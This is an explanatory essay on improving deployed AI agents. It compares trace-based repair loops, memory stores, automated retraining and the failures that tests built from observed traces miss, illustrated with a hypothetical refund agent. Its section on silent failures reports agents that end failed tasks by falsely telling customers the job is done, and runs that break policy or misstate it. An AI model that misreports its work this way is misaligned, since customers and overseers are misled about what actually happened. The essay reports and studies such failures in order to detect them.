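# Continual learning in deployed AI agents and the limits of fixing only observed failures

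## How deployed agents work and how they are improved

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies now run agents in customer service, banking, software maintenance and many other fields, and the agents make mistakes. The usual way to improve an agent is to read the stored records of its work, find the failures, change the agent until they stop, and keep those failures as tests for later versions. Critics object that this practice addresses only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed. They want systems that deal with failures in advance and systems that learn continually from their own work. People often make these two demands together, but a system can meet either without the other.

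### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles 100,000 refund conversations a day. A customer writes that a jacket arrived with a broken zip. The model receives this message, the shop's instructions and a list of the tools it may call, and outputs a request to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs its next request, perhaps to verify the customer's identity or fetch the refund policy. The cycle repeats until the refund has gone through and the model writes a closing reply.

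The harness is everything around the model in this cycle: the instructions, the tools, the code that routes difficult cases to staff, and checks such as requiring human approval for refunds above $100. The model and harness together determine what the customer gets. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out that testing "the agent" therefore means testing both together.

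Each run leaves a trace, which is the stored record of its inputs, tool calls, results and final output. The shop collects 100,000 traces a day. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 400 people a full eight-hour shift, so the team reads a sample and leaves most unread. At this volume, even a mistake that occurs in one run in 10,000 happens about ten times a day.

A trace can also mislead. The model may end with a message that the money is on its way when the payment system shows no refund. Anthropic therefore separates the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the shop's systems when the run ends.

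An evaluation dataset is a fixed set of test cases, each with a rule for judging whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic outlines a test case for this job, in which the agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of no more than $100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. It also checks that the ticket and the refund have the right final status. A second language model makes the more subjective judgments of whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

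A single run of such a case proves little, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of passing three attempts in a row. The grading rule can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

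### Why most agents do not improve on the job

The refund agent is by default no better at refunds after a year and about 36 million conversations than it was on its first day, for two reasons.

The model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are frozen. The model uses them to compute its outputs in a conversation, but this does not change them. The shop is also unlikely to retrain the model itself. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 70% relied on off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, which are available only through the provider's service. The data come from April to November 2025 and lean towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact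 shares are not very reliable. But the reason the teams gave still applies: instructions carry over to a new model better than retrained weights do, and they take less data to get right.

The other reason is that each session starts afresh. The agent can adapt quite well within one conversation. If a customer explains that she paid by gift card and wants the money back on the card, her correction becomes part of the model's input and the agent acts on it. That input is gone when the conversation ends, so the agent, with the same instructions and weights, makes the same mistake with the next gift-card customer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before."

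The harness could change in the meantime, but usually only when somebody edits it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% of deployed agents relied on instructions that people wrote by hand, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* describes most agent systems as manually configured and static after deployment. A static agent can even get worse at its job if, for example, the shop adds a product line or a new courier and nobody updates the instructions.

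Upgrading to a newer model does not reliably help either. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their instructions and tests had become tailored to one model's behavior, and that an upgrade could break a working agent. At least one team kept an old model running alongside the new one for that reason.

### Where a change can be stored

For an agent to learn from experience, the resulting change has to be stored somewhere. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), a post on the blog of the agent-tooling company LangChain, names three places: the model, the harness, and the context outside the harness that configures it, which many people call memory.

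One way to improve an agent is to change its model's weights through further training. If the refund agent keeps confusing ordinary wear with manufacturing defects in customers' photographs, even when it has the right policy and clear instructions, the shop could train the model on several thousand photographs labelled with the correct verdicts. The new skill would then be stored in the weights and apply to every conversation. Arize's *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software for agents, reserves retraining for gaps in ability that persist after the team has put everything else right. Training on new data can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

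Engineers change the harness by editing its instructions or code. If the agent sometimes pays the same refund twice, an engineer can add a check that blocks a second payment on one order. Other fixes need only new wording. Arize describes an order-support agent that states the status of an order it has never looked up, which is fixed by adding an instruction to ask for the order number first and never infer a status.

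Harness changes can outlast the problems they were made to fix. Anthropic's engineers report in *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its input approached the maximum length, so they added input resets to the harness. Such fixes assume the model cannot do something, and the engineers warn that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

The third place is a memory store, which holds lessons outside the model and adds them to its input on later tasks. The refund agent might write a note that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day before they arrive, so the agent should wait a day before refunding a parcel reported missing. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a system in which the model outputs commands to view, create, edit or delete files in a directory, and the developer's software carries them out. At the start of each task,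 the model checks the directory for anything relevant. The documentation gives the example of a customer-service agent whose directory contains a file of refund policies.

Memory can have a narrower reach than weights or harness. Chase notes that developers more often keep memory per user, team or organisation than for the agent as a whole, whereas they mostly change weights and harness for everyone at once. The shop can choose how widely to share each note. A wrong note about one customer's preferred payment method can do little harm, but a wrong note about the courier, once shared, can affect every missing-parcel complaint among the day's 100,000 conversations.

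An agent can have a memory store without learning continually. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a bank of past runs, mostly produced by a scripted expert, and retrieved the most similar ones into its input. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text environment, they report a success rate of 83.6%, against 29.9% for the same model without examples. The comparison is rough because it draws partly on figures from other papers, but the gap is large. However, the bank is fixed before deployment and read-only, so the agent would be no better on its thousandth task than on its first.

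### When the failure is dealt with, and who makes the change

The case against the repair loop depends on two questions that knowing where a change is stored does not answer. The first is whether anyone deals with a failure before it occurs in deployment or only afterwards. The second is whether engineers make the change by shipping a release or the system makes it as it works. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses the second question to define "self-evolving" agents. Its criterion is the "locus of autonomy", whatever the training method, so a pipeline in which engineers select the data and schedule the updates is conventional even if it uses the latest reinforcement learning.

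The double refund illustrates three of the four combinations. In the ordinary case, retroactive fixing, reviewers find the error in the traces, and engineers add the check and keep the conversation as a test. Alternatively, the team has a second language model play difficult customers before launch, a method Anthropic recommends for conversational agents. One simulated customer asks for a refund twice, the agent pays twice, and engineers add the same check before any real customer uses the agent. Their work is just as manual, and the agent learns nothing once it is live.

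A system can also update itself from its past sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and memory store, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory for later sessions. For the refund agent, dreaming could find the double payments in the day's sessions and add a note to check for an earlier refund. This is learning from a stream of experience, and it needs no engineer if the developer lets the changes through automatically, but it uses only sessions that have already taken place.

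The remaining combination, a system that deals with failures in advance by itself, has few examples. *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) comes close. It describes an agent that rewrites itself, first predicting how a proposed change will affect each task. The agent may revise the change before it is evaluated, and afterwards it compares its predictions with the results to improve its forecasting. Zhao reports up to 46% higher average performance than HyperAgents, the self-modifying system on which the method builds, across four fields that include coding and grading mathematics. The method only partly fits the fourth cell. The failures it predicts are side effects of the agent's own changes on known kinds of task, whereas the shop worries about what customers will do next, and the results come from benchmarks rather than a live service.

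| | Engineers make the change in a release | The system makes the change as it works |
|---|---|---|
| **After the failure has occurred** | Reviewers find double refunds in the traces; engineers add a check and a test | Dreaming reviews past sessions and rewrites the memory store |
| **Before the failure has occurred** | Simulated customers trigger a double refund before launch; engineers add the check | An agent predicts which tasks its own proposed change would break, and revises the change |

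The columns are less distinct than they appear in the table. With dreaming, the developer can ask to review every memory change before it takes effect, so a person again decides what is released. Timing also varies, and Chase distinguishes updates that run afterwards as a separate job, as dreaming does, from updates that the agent makes during a task.

The rows matter more to the shop's customers. Suppose the double refund occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the team needs a week to notice it and ship the check. About 70 wrong payments go out. If a nightly rewrite of the memory catches the failure and the note works, about 10 go out. If a simulated customer exposes it before launch, none do. Faster learning reduces the losses from each new failure but does not prevent the first day's losses, and losses start again with the next kind of failure unless the earlier lesson happens to cover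 it. Simulation does not prevent losses from failures that no simulated customer triggered.

### Two meanings of continual learning

In machine-learning research, "continual learning" has an older and narrower meaning, which is updating a model's parameters over a sequence of tasks, or of shifting data, while preserving what the model could already do. A researcher might train a model on clothing refunds, then on electronics, then on gift cards, and test it after each stage on all the earlier ones. According to Arize, such a study has to measure performance on the new task, retention and forgetting of the old ones, and transfer, which is how much training on one task helps with another.

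In product writing, "continual learning" has a much broader meaning. Arize applies it to any governed process that turns evidence from production into tested changes to an agent's instructions, tools, memory or, occasionally, weights. Vendors also call this "continuous learning". Arize sells software for this process and so has an interest in the broad definition, but its guide openly distinguishes the two senses.

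The dispute depends on which meaning of continual learning is used. In the product sense, the team that reads traces and ships a weekly check for double refunds is already doing continual learning, so the critics are demanding something the shop already has. In the research sense, even dreaming doesn't qualify, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A definition that keeps the useful part of both is lasting improvement from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities. This definition allows the change to be stored anywhere, but keeps the researchers' requirement that earlier abilities be retained. That requirement matters outside the weights too, because a new instruction about gift cards can make the agent worse at handling ordinary card payments.

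The weekly repair loop meets this definition only if one counts the whole shop, including its engineers, as the learner. The agent does not improve from experience on its own, and if the engineers left, it would stay as it was at their last release.

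## Turning observed failures into tests and fixes

In the repair loop, a team samples traces, marks what went wrong, sorts the failures into types and looks for the step that caused each type. It then writes a test, changes the agent, runs all the tests, releases the new version and goes back to sampling. OpenAI's runnable tutorial notebook, *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, covers most of these steps with an agent that answers a prospective buyer's questions about a fictional company, and the refund agent needs the same steps.

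Suppose a customer orders a jacket for $80 and a scarf for $40, uses a voucher for 25% off and pays $90. She returns the jacket, which cost her $60 after the discount, and the agent refunds $80.

### Finding the failure and its cause

She is unlikely to complain about an extra $20. The refund is also below the $100 threshold at which the harness requires human approval, so the only sign of the mistake is in a trace that probably nobody has read. If the mistake happens in one conversation in 500, the shop overpays about 200 customers a day and loses $4,000. A team that reads 300 random traces, which takes about ten hours, has a 45% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

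Teams can improve these odds by also choosing traces that look suspicious. The sampling method in *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain's collection of guides to evaluating AI products on hamel.dev, combines a random sample with targeted review. The shop might target refunds that its finance staff later questioned. Targeted review finds more failures per hour, but teams can estimate how common a failure is only from the random sample.

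A reviewer who finds the jacket conversation writes down what the agent did and what it should have done. In OpenAI's tutorial, each such note has a summary, a list of things a good answer must contain and a list of claims it must not make. One note concerns Northstar Bank and Northstar Capital Markets, two customers of the fictional company. Neither accounts for more than about 21% of recurring revenue, but they have the same parent, which accounts for about a third. A finance specialist would know to add them together. A language model also comments on every trace. OpenAI stores its comments separately from the specialist's, on the grounds that the model widens coverage while the specialist knows which details matter.

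Next the team sorts its notes into failure types. A failure type is a class of failures with a common cause, which one good fix could remove. Suppose the team has 60 failures, and 18 of them involve a wrong refund amount. The wrong amount is only a symptom. On a closer reading, 11 of the 18 involve vouchers, four involve delivery charges, and in three the model used the wrong line of the order. Each group needs its own fix.

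Software can make a first attempt at the grouping when there are too many traces for people to sort. In another tutorial, OpenAI uses synthetic traces from a simulated car-ordering system. It turns each run into a short document, groups the documents into recurring patterns, and then examines one pattern to find which part of the system a person should inspect. OpenAI says the goal is to direct attention rather than to build a perfect taxonomy.

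To find the cause of the overpayments, an engineer reads a trace from the start and looks for the earliest step that went wrong. The order lookup returned $80 as the jacket's price and listed the discount separately, as one sum for the whole order. The shop's instructions tell the agent to refund the item's price and do not mention discounts. The model requested $80, and the payment system paid it. In its closing reply, the agent correctly told the customer that $80 was on its way, so a reviewer who read only that reply would have found nothing wrong.

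In its tutorial, OpenAI uses a program called HALO to diagnose problems from traces and instructs it to distinguish three causes. The harness may lack a requirement, it may contain a requirement that the agent does not reliably follow, or the software or logging may have a defect. The choice of fix depends on the cause. If the instructions already told the agent to deduct discounts, repeating them might not help much, and a check in code would be safer. Here the requirement is missing, and the lookup tool makes the right amount hard to work out. The engineer can test this explanation by replaying the conversation with the $60 figure added to the lookup result. If the refund is then correct in all ten of ten attempts, the diagnosis is probably right.

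### Writing the test

The test case recreates the order and the customer's request. As in Anthropic's refund test, software checks the payment record and a second model grades the explanation. OpenAI's tests also combine checks for specific words with grading by a model that uses a written rubric. The model's grades need checking too, and hamel.dev has a guide to comparing them with human labels.

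The new test should fail on the current agent. If it passes, it does not reproduce the failure, and a pass after the fix won't show that the fix worked. In OpenAI's tutorial, a model generated five tests from five runs of the agent, and all five passed when the testing software graded the saved answers from those same runs, so no fix could be checked against a failing test. OpenAI had also written the "human" feedback in advance, one note per question, so it was not based on anything the agent did. By default, a single model, GPT-5.5, writes the answers, comments on them, generates the tests and grades the results, so a misunderstanding at one stage could easily recur at the others.

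The notebook ends after HALO ranks its proposed changes and writes instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The top proposals were to give the agent an explicit record of key facts and rules, tighten the checks on its output files, and keep the five tests permanently. The tutorial shows how to connect the steps, but it doesn't include a run of a changed agent, so it provides no evidence that the agent improves. OpenAI recommends that people check whether generated tests are accurate and representative before adding them to the permanent set.

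### How a fix breaks other behaviour

Suppose the shop's engineer adds a sentence to the instructions telling the agent to hand the conversation to a member of staff if it is unsure of the refund amount. The jacket test checks only that the agent refunds no more than $60. The agent now refunds nothing and hands the customer over, so the test passes.

After the release, the share of conversations that go to staff rises from 5% to 12%. Staff receive 7,000 more conversations a day, which at five minutes each would occupy more than 70 people for a full shift. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to nearly $12,000 a day, about three times the overpayments.

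The sentence has this effect because it enters the model's input in every conversation, although the failure concerned only orders with vouchers. "Unsure" also has no clear boundary, since many refunds involve some doubt, such as a blurred photograph or a delivery charge that may not be refundable. The engineer cannot tell from the wording how the model will weigh the new sentence against an older instruction to resolve requests promptly. A check in code has more predictable effects, but it can also be too broad. A check that blocked every refund above the price paid for the item would also block legitimate refunds that include delivery.

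The jacket test could not have revealed the problem, because it contains one discounted order and no ordinary ones. The team also needs regression tests, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version must still handle. In its car-ordering tutorial, OpenAI counts escalating a straightforward case unnecessarily as a finding in itself. The shop could similarly test a full-price jacket with a broken zip, where the agent passes only if it pays the refund without involving staff. The team should also tighten the original test to require a refund of exactly $60.

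For the second attempt, the engineer deletes the sentence about handovers, changes the lookup tool to return the amount paid for each item, and tells the agent to refund that amount. The team runs every test several times and then releases the change. The team's next sample should include both voucher orders and handovers. Developers following the tutorial can require human approval for trace reviews, test refinements, code changes and deployment, or automate all of these steps once they trust the tests enough.

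### Why practitioners start from observed failures

One reason to work in this order is that nobody can list an agent's mistakes in advance, as Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*. A classifier with two labels can be wrong in only two ways, but an agent that copies invoices into a database can misread the due date, the amount or the currency, confuse the payer with the biller, or make the wrong tool call. Ng therefore advises teams to build a prototype quickly, examine a handful of its outputs by hand, and only then decide which errors to measure. A team that wrote all its tests before launch would mostly test for mistakes it could easily imagine, and might not think of one voucher spread over two items. An observed failure also gives evidence of how often it happens and what it costs,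 which helps the shop decide what to fix first.

Traces also make causes easier to find. Trivedy (2026) argues in *Improving Agents is a Data Mining Problem*, a post for LangChain, that developers cannot predict an agent's behaviour by reading its definition and so need to study what it did. Ng warns against quick fixes before identifying the root cause, and compares error analysis to a musician practising the passages where she stumbles instead of playing the whole piece again. The shop added the handover instruction without finding the root cause, so the instruction addressed the symptom, an uncertain amount, and left the lookup tool unchanged.

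Trivedy recommends turning every production failure into a test, and describes tests as "training data for agents" because the team keeps changing the agent until it passes them. A test for the voucher error can catch it if it returns with a new model, even after the engineer who fixed it has left. Like Arize, Trivedy advises teams to try harness changes before retraining, because they can see the effects sooner.

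LangChain reports a 13.7% improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from changing only the agent's harness, which is inexpensive. However, the company used scores on the same benchmark to guide those changes, so the figure does not show how much the agent would improve on other work.

All four practitioners have something to sell. LangChain sells LangSmith Engine, which reads traces, finds problems and generates fixes and tests. OpenAI sells the models and the coding agent in its tutorial, Husain sells a course on evaluation, and Ng's letter promotes his course on agents. Ng also calls a disciplined process of evaluation and error analysis the biggest predictor of how fast a team progresses, but his letter includes no comparison between teams. The basic argument does not depend on that claim, since a real overpayment, unlike an imagined one, proves that the failure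 can happen. This supports starting with observed failures but does not show how far a team can get with those alone.

### An automated repair loop

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this loop for small language models, repairing them by retraining their weights. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the engineer's job of querying the logs, preparing training data, starting training runs and comparing the results. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which sells the system, and they tested it on the company's own platform.

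The system begins with labelled failures. Each log entry contains an input, the deployed model's output, a pass or fail verdict, the reasoning behind the verdict and a corrected output. A human reviewer or an automatic judge has to supply the verdicts and corrections before the system can start.

Pioneer Agent then sorts the failures into a taxonomy, marking each group as either fixable by training or caused by something else, such as a badly designed prompt or an ambiguous input. Before it trains on a group, it checks that the weakness is systematic by writing new inputs that should trigger it and running the deployed model on them. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the system writes inputs close to the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it lengthens inputs that the model previously handled correctly until the model fails. These tests can expose errors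 that no customer has yet encountered, but only errors similar to failures already in the log.

The new training set has up to three parts:

- Corrected examples make up 40–60%. They are the failed inputs with the right answers.
- Hard negatives make up 25–35%. They resemble the failures but have a different right answer. For the shop's photographs of damaged clothes, a seam that split through a manufacturing defect could be paired with a similar seam that wore out.
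- Replayed data from the model's previous training makes up 10–20% and reduces forgetting. The system leaves this part out if the model has had no earlier training for the task.

Each round of training restarts from the original base model, so undoing a bad update only requires going back to the previous dataset. By default, the system accepts a new model if it scores at least 96% on the old failures and fails no more than two of a sample of cases that the deployed model got right. It applies the same limit to the tests from the previous round, so that a new repair does not undo an older one.

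Atreja and colleagues set the limit as a fixed number of broken cases because a percentage would allow more of them on a larger test set. But a fixed number allows a higher failure rate on a smaller sample. One of their trials used 198 cases, so two failures would have been about 1%. A change that broke 1% of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations would cause about 1,000 new failures a day, five times the number of overpayments it might have been meant to fix.

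AdaptFT-Bench, built to test Pioneer Agent, has seven main scenarios that use synthetic logs generated from public benchmarks. The logs arrive in three stages, in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the entries are "poisonous", meaning that training on them unchanged would teach the wrong behaviour. In one maths problem, for example, "bought" has become "didn't buy", but the recorded answer still assumes the purchase. Pioneer Agent tries to filter these entries out. The comparison method, naive retraining, trains once per stage on everything, including many wrong or missing corrections.

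| Task and model | Pioneer Agent, clean data only | Pioneer Agent, best version after three noisy stages | Naive retraining, clean data only | Naive retraining, after three noisy stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge), Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
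| Trivia (TriviaQA), Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval), Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| News summaries (XSum), Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 43.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum), Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

The summarisation scores measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary in pairs of consecutive words, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. Pioneer Agent's scores rose in all seven scenarios. They could not have fallen, because the system keeps the previous model whenever retraining makes the results worse. This is sensible for a live service, but it means that the lack of declines is not evidence that retraining is reliable.

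The final gap between the two methods on trivia was 43 points, 76.1 against 33.1. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a decline, in which naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but the naive model lost only 0.9 points on trivia between its first version and its last. Its largest loss over the whole sequence was 6.9 points, on maths, and it gained 2.9 on science questions. The trivia gap was already 39.5 points when both methods had trained only on clean data, so very little of it comes from the noisy logs.

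In a more controlled maths experiment, every training example had a correct answer, even the harmful ones. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, against 64.4% for naive retraining and 71.2% for a model trained only on clean benchmark data. The test had 572 questions, so the one-point lead over clean data is about six questions. Atreja and colleagues suggest that practice on harmless noise, such as typing errors, made their model more robust. The results do not support this explanation well, because their model scored slightly lower on the noisy questions than the one trained only on clean data (61.7% against 62.6%). Most of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from keeping harmful examples out of the training set.

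Two further trials used public benchmark data that Fastino served through its platform without adding noise. In one, a model sorted customers' requests into 30 intents and got 2,546 of 2,999 right (84.9%). Pioneer Agent found clear patterns among the 453 failures. For instance, the model had put 39 of 40 misclassified questions about flight status under "time", apparently because they began with "how long". After training on 1,254 examples, the new model got 450 of the 453 old failures right (99.3%) and still got 197 of the 198 sampled successes right.

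The abstract presents the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the 84.9% covers all the requests and the 99.3% covers only the earlier failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures. The 99.3% therefore measures how well the model learned the corrections, and its accuracy on new requests could be lower.

The repair was less complete in the other trial, on finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where it resolved about 70% of the failures. The original model mostly marked names that were not there. Pioneer Agent added many passages without names to the training data, switched to a larger model and raised the confidence required to mark a name. The score, which accounts for both missed and false names on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.345 to 0.810.

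Even these automated repairs broke other behaviour. One of the three remaining errors in the intent trial was a wrong label in the benchmark. Pioneer Agent added 17 training examples to fix the other two, but this broke about four other cases, and the score on the old failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then went back to the earlier version. When Pioneer Agent trained a spam filter, it added examples of spam the filter had missed. The filter then flagged legitimate messages, so Pioneer Agent had to add difficult legitimate messages to the training data too. The shop's handover instruction, a change to the harness, also broke other behaviour.

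The intent repair took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48, so retraining need not be expensive. It is harder to judge reliably which conversations failed. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that a deployment without systematic quality monitoring cannot directly benefit from their system. The system could repair the $20 overpayments only after a reviewer or an automatic judge had marked a polite and apparently successful conversation as a failure.

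## What tests built from observed traces miss

After a few months of the repair loop, the shop's agent might pass all 300 of its tests, each built from a real mistake, and still give some customers the wrong refund. This is a common complaint, which hamel.dev describes as "tests pass while users still encounter problems."

Many of those who argue that fixing observed failures is not enough sell monitoring software for agents, but researchers have made parts of the argument too. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has enough tests. Teams testing ordinary software can at least measure what share of the code their tests execute. That measure is of little use for an agent, whose behaviour depends on which tools the model chooses and how it reasons, so teams rely on their own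 judgment about which cases to include.

### Rare failures are missing from the sample

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, a team that reads n randomly chosen traces misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. The refund agent would make a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 runs about ten times a day, but a team reading 1,000 traces would have a 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the team would have to read about 30,000 traces, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

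Small trials before launch have the same weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

The repair loop will probably find the failure if the team can wait, because samples add up. A team that reads 1,000 new traces every week will have read 52,000 after a year, and its chance of still having missed the failure is then below 1%. But on average it would take about ten weeks to see the first case, and by then the agent would have made the mistake about 700 times.

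Dismissing a failure this rare is reasonable if it is a single minor mistake, but much less reasonable if the agent has hundreds of rare failures or if one of them has serious consequences.

### Some failures are recorded but nobody notices them

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that run language models, separates loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure crashes the software or returns an error, so monitoring catches it and engineers fix it. In a silent failure, every health check passes but the result is wrong, so the failure persists and rarely appears in bug reports. The catalogue classifies only five failures this way, so it offers an explanation of why silent failures persist rather than a measurement of how often they do.

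Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured one type of silent failure on τ2-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers, where each task has a known correct final state. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 36% of those failures the closing message claimed that the job was done. In the retail tasks the share was 47%, so about one in ten of all retail runs ended with a false claim of success. These tasks are probably harder than the shop's average conversation, but this is the failure the shop should worry about, because a customer could be told that her refund is on its way when it isn't.

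Customers do not reliably report such failures. Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems. A customer still waiting for her money may phone the shop two weeks later without anyone connecting her call to the conversation that the agent marked as resolved.

A language model that screens the traces will also miss many of these cases. Advani tried five models as judges with five different prompts, and also gave judges the full task specification. A judge's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, apparently because the judges took confident closing messages as proof that the work was done. A much simpler classifier, based on word frequencies, scored 0.83 on tasks not in its training data.

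The shop could check the payment system instead of relying on the agent's message. This is easy and is enough to detect a refund that never went through. In τ2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were false successes, although one set of tasks does not prove that the checking was the reason. But a payment check does not catch the $80 refund for the $60 jacket, because the agent's message matches the payment record. Catching that error requires knowing the right final state, which τ2-bench supplies for every task but the shop would have to work out for each live conversation.

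A run can end in the right state and still contain a failure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27–78% of them involved a violation, such as an action that broke the company's policy or a false statement about that policy. GPT-5 judged the runs, and Advani's results are a reason to distrust the exact percentages. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software projects. In 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on two sets of security-related tasks, it confirms 170 silent failures that standard tests did not reveal.

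Averages can also hide a failure that affects only some customers. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) warns that a system can have acceptable overall scores while its decisions are consistently wrong for one group of users. If the refund agent miscalculated every refund in a foreign currency, and 1% of customers paid that way, its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

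Software that groups similar traces, as in OpenAI's car-ordering tutorial, can reveal some of these failures. The head of the analytics company Distributional recommends it in the TWIML AI Podcast's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026). His company sells such software and sponsored the episode, but the method is sensible. Someone still has to look at the group and recognise that the behaviour is wrong.

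Anyone reviewing the traces needs permission to read them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users during August and early September. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

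### Traces contain only the jobs that users tried

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size but has heard that the chat only handles refunds, so she phones the shop. Her request leaves no trace, so the team cannot turn it into a test. The agent's scores on refunds could keep rising while many of the customers it refunds would have preferred an exchange.

Attackers are also missing from most early traces. A new refund agent may have no fraud attempts in its records until fraudsters discover it, and ordinary customers' messages do not show whether it can resist fraud. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned requirements such as security, performance and resilience.

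However, traces cover more than this premise suggests. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* notes that an open text box invites requests the product team never anticipated. In 100,000 conversations a day, some customers will surely ask the refund agent for an exchange, a discount or help with a broken kettle from another shop. These requests will surprise the engineers more often than test cases they invent, which is one reason to start from observed failures.

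The premise is therefore fairly weak for an established service with a large and varied customer base, but strong just before an expansion. If the shop opens in another country, or gives the agent a tool that ships replacement goods, it has no traces of the new work, and a perfect score on the old tests is almost no evidence that the launch is safe.

### Users, tools and the agent change after the team writes the tests

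A test set reflects what the team knew when it wrote the tests. Future AGI's *Static Eval Sets Can't Catch Six Kinds of Drift*, a post from a company that sells evaluation software, describes how such tests become outdated. If a courier changes the format of its tracking data, a test that uses stored data in the old format will still pass while the live agent misreads every parcel. If engineers rewrite the agent's instructions but keep the old grading rule, the agent can pass by behaving in ways the shop no longer wants.

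One of the post's six kinds of drift, the accumulation of errors over many steps, is not really drift, because it was already present when the team wrote its tests. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without an error in only 66% of runs, which is a good reason to test whole conversations. The post misstates this result as two-thirds of sessions going wrong, when it should be one-third.

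Changes to an agent can create failures that no earlier trace could have contained. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to clear old reasoning from the model's input when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once per return, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Users complained that the agent was forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic shipped a fix 15 days after releasing the change.

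A known failure can also become much more common. One of the faults in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem sent requests to the wrong type of server. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A team that ranked faults by their frequency in mid-August would have ranked this one too low.

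There is weaker evidence that these tests miss failures because users' requests change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by having it answer conversations from an earlier model's deployment (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic test environment, the worst would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test and live environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what people wrote.

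This result supports the critics' claims about tools more than their claims about users. It also comes from ChatGPT, whose huge user base probably changes more gradually than the shop's customers do in the week before Christmas.

Teams can keep a test set from becoming badly outdated by adding new cases every week. Future AGI recommends sampling failing traces weekly and turning the hardest 5–10% into tests. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from seven companies, likewise contrasts benchmarks, which researchers build once, with production tests, which have to keep changing. But a failure enters the test set only after at least one customer has met it, and the tests for a new version of the agent still come from older versions' mistakes.

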